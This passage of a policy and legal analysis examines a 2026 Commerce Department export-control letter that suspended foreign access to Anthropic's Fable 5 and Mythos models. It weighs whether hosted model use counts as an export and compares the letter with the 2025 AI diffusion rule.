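Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. The next day, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed that the government had warned Anthropic and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the Fable 5 jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on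 Anthropic*.

Concern about Chinese access to Mythos may also have motivated the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials were worried about this, though it was unclear which organization had used the model or how. That concern would fit the letter's stated grounds better than the safeguard problem does.

Anthropic objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It had tested the safeguards with the US government before launch and had said publicly that perfect safeguards were probably not possible yet. It agreed that the government should be able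 to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent process.

Accounts of Anthropic's response conflict, and they come mostly from anonymous sources or people with a stake in the matter. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says the company first answered that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic says the company never refused to resolve the issue.

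The evidence on the technical question is better, although most of it comes from Anthropic. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, the order kept little from Chinese intelligence that a Chinese model could not provide. But the tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had reported, so they could not show what else the same method might have drawn from a model that Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws.

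Commerce released no technical assessment with the order. In July, Under Secretary Kessler told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. According to Anthropic, researchers from that center tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

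### The legal basis

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a license for a particular item or transaction. Exporters normally find their obligations in published regulations, but an is-informed letter binds only its recipient, takes effect immediately and usually stays confidential. BIS sent such letters to Nvidia in 2025 about chip exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

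Brian Egan writes in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers, often before issuing a public rule. He therefore does not consider the tool new, but he calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end user", or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter, however, covered foreign people from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this odd and points out that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made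 possible.

Commerce could answer that users' stated locations are unreliable online, so a restriction on customers who admit to being in China would have missed the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic had reported in February. This is a good reason to check customers' identities everywhere, but it does not explain why a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic had hired and could supervise posed the same risk.

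The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The statute gives is-informed letters as an example of an interim control, which helps Commerce's case. But the same section sets out an interagency process, with public notice, for identifying those technologies first. In a June 18 letter, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

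Kessler testified that the letter had not gone through an interagency review. He said is-informed letters do not require approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications. This does not fully answer the House members, who had asked how the models came to count as an emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

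Commerce may need only one of the two provisions to hold up, but both apply only if there is an export, a reexport or a transfer.

### Is using a model an export?

When a customer in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the request goes to a server, the model computes an answer there, and text comes back. If the server is in the United States, the weights never leave the country. Commerce could argue that one of several things was the export:

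| Possible export | Whom it covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who can open the file, and anyone who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the file |
| The answers | Users who receive controlled technical information | Most answers contain none |
| Access to the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long held that remote use of software is not an export |

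Commerce's authority is least controversial over the weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls them the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. Commerce therefore had a strong legal basis when its letter required a license to send the weights abroad or show them to a foreign employee. But Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights would not affect people using the model over the internet. It could also shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

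The Harvard Law Review essay gives the best case against treating access as an export. For someone inside the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. A person typing questions into Fable 5 does not see its weights, architecture, or code.

BIS's long-standing position on cloud services and hosted software supports the same conclusion. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory opinions underlying that position were still on the agency's website in June 2026.

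Many in Congress also seem to think that BIS lacks this power. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). When two senators introduced their version, the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) said the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access. The bill was still before Congress at the end of July. It is at most suggestive evidence that BIS lacks the power, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency arguably already has.

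The government's best argument is that some of the model's answers could be controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use other items, and the EAR covers some software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer explaining how to build or use such software could therefore qualify. Because the user receives the answer, it would not matter that the weights are not transferred.

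This argument could support a ban on certain kinds of answers. To justify blocking every answer, including help with a recipe or a translation, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute. The letter named the two models but did not mention their answers or specify which controlled items those answers might help someone build.

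Commerce could also argue that access amounts to a release because it makes distillation possible. The Harvard essay compares distillation to working back from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can recover something like the original source code from object code, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive only for users inside the country, because sending object code abroad is an export. For the customer in Paris, the simpler objection is that no part of the model has crossed the border in any form, and a distilled copy would be a different model.

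Some lawyers defended the order on practical grounds. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the view that officials who fear the release of dangerous capabilities should stop it first and settle the technical merits later. That makes sense when the harm would be irreversible. It also explains why Commerce chose a letter over a slower rule, although urgency does not make the use of a hosted model an export.

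One defense that the Harvard essay offers Anthropic, the exemption for published software, seems weak. Many people had used Fable 5, but Anthropic had not published it in the sense the EAR requires. The essay also considers whether sanctions law would have given the government a better basis for the order. The Treasury Department already uses sanctions to restrict some cloud services for Russia. But the statute that authorizes those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify.

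Ordinary use of a hosted model is thus probably not an export under the existing rules. Commerce evidently disagreed, since Lutnick wrote in his second letter of permitting trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

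The legal grounds for the order were therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees, although nobody had publicly accused them of anything. They were weakest for anonymous users abroad, who were the most likely to misuse the model.

### The letter and the diffusion rule compared

| | Letter of June 12, 2026 | Diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and comment | None; a private letter with immediate effect | Public text, 120 days to comply with most of it, comments after it took effect |
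| What needs a license | Two named models, in practice including their use online | The weights of any closed model above the threshold |
| Foreign staff | License needed, even for Anthropic's own | No license for permanent staff of American and partner companies |
| Allies | Same treatment as other foreign countries | License exception for companies from 18 partners |
| Criterion known in advance | None | 10^26 training operations |

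BIS did not collect comments before either the diffusion rule or the June letter took effect. But anyone could read the rule and BIS's reasons for it, and companies had months to object or prepare. The public saw the text of the June letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Anthropic had to comply within hours, and its customers had no warning.

BIS's 2025 rule controlled model weights and deliberately left API access unrestricted, whereas the June 2026 letter cut off that access. Mayer Brown says Commerce may have been treating a model itself as controlled technology for the first time, which would leave other developers unsure what the controlled item is.

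Foreign staff fared much worse under Lutnick's first letter than under the diffusion rule, because the letter lacked the rule's exception for permanent employees. Two weeks passed before Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff work on Mythos 5 again. Companies hire many of their AI researchers from abroad, so a lasting order of this kind could have damaged even a laboratory with no foreign customers.

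Allies lost the most compared with the 2025 rule. Under the letter's terms, the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, needed the same license as a Russian company. Poland and Switzerland had complained in 2025 about being left off a list of favored countries, but the order had no such list. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that allies should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at them. That seems right, since Americans lost access to the models too, but a European hospital or bank that depended on Fable 5 would have lost it whatever the order's intent.

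The letter's most serious fault is that it gave no criterion. A developer could check the 10^26 threshold before training, however poorly that number measured danger, but could not have worked out from the June letter whether its next model would face a similar order. The House members asked whether other models had the same capabilities and whether Commerce had judged them by the same standard. Anthropic warned that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases, because every safeguard in the industry has some weakness.

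Acting without a criterion gave Commerce flexibility. Officials writing a threshold in 2025 could not have anticipated a specific problem with one model's safeguards, and officials who find such a problem may have only days to act. As a compromise, Mayer Brown suggests that once Commerce knows which technical features worry it, it could publish them in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that have no permanent entry yet, so that all developers would face the same test.

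The threat of another letter remained after June 30. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter amounted to the mandatory licensing the order had explicitly ruled out. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. A developer that expects a letter if it declines has little choice, so the scheme works more like a license without published conditions.

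### Each tool in the other's situation

If BIS had been enforcing the diffusion rule in June 2026, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online. Its weights were above the rule's threshold if Vladimir Nesov's estimate is right, but the rule placed no limits on API customers. Anthropic's foreign engineers could have kept working on a fix. To take the model offline, the government would have had to persuade Anthropic or use another legal power, because the rule did not address weak safeguards on a model whose weights stay with its developer.

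The rule also would not have addressed the reported worry about Chinese access to Mythos if the user reached the model through an online account. It would have applied only if a partner had wanted its own copy of the weights.

In January 2025 BIS was worried about where the weights themselves would end up. Sending the June letter to every leading American laboratory would have stopped exports of weights immediately, without anyone having to count training operations. Under Anthropic's reading of the letter, it would also have shut down most of the world's leading chatbots.

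A narrower letter could have avoided this by covering only the weight file and exempting permanent staff. It would have had a much firmer legal basis than the June order, because copying a file to a foreign server is an export under any reading of the law. Only a handful of companies had closed models near the frontier, so BIS would have needed few letters. BIS could have set security conditions in each license, though other companies would not have known the conditions.

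Letters could not have replaced the rest of the rule. They would not have covered a French laboratory that trained a model on American chips, because its weights became subject to US law only through the rule's foreign direct product provision. BIS would also have had to know about each new developer in time to write to it. If the letters named particular models, as the one to Anthropic did, every new model might have needed another letter, whereas the rule covered any closed model that crossed the threshold.
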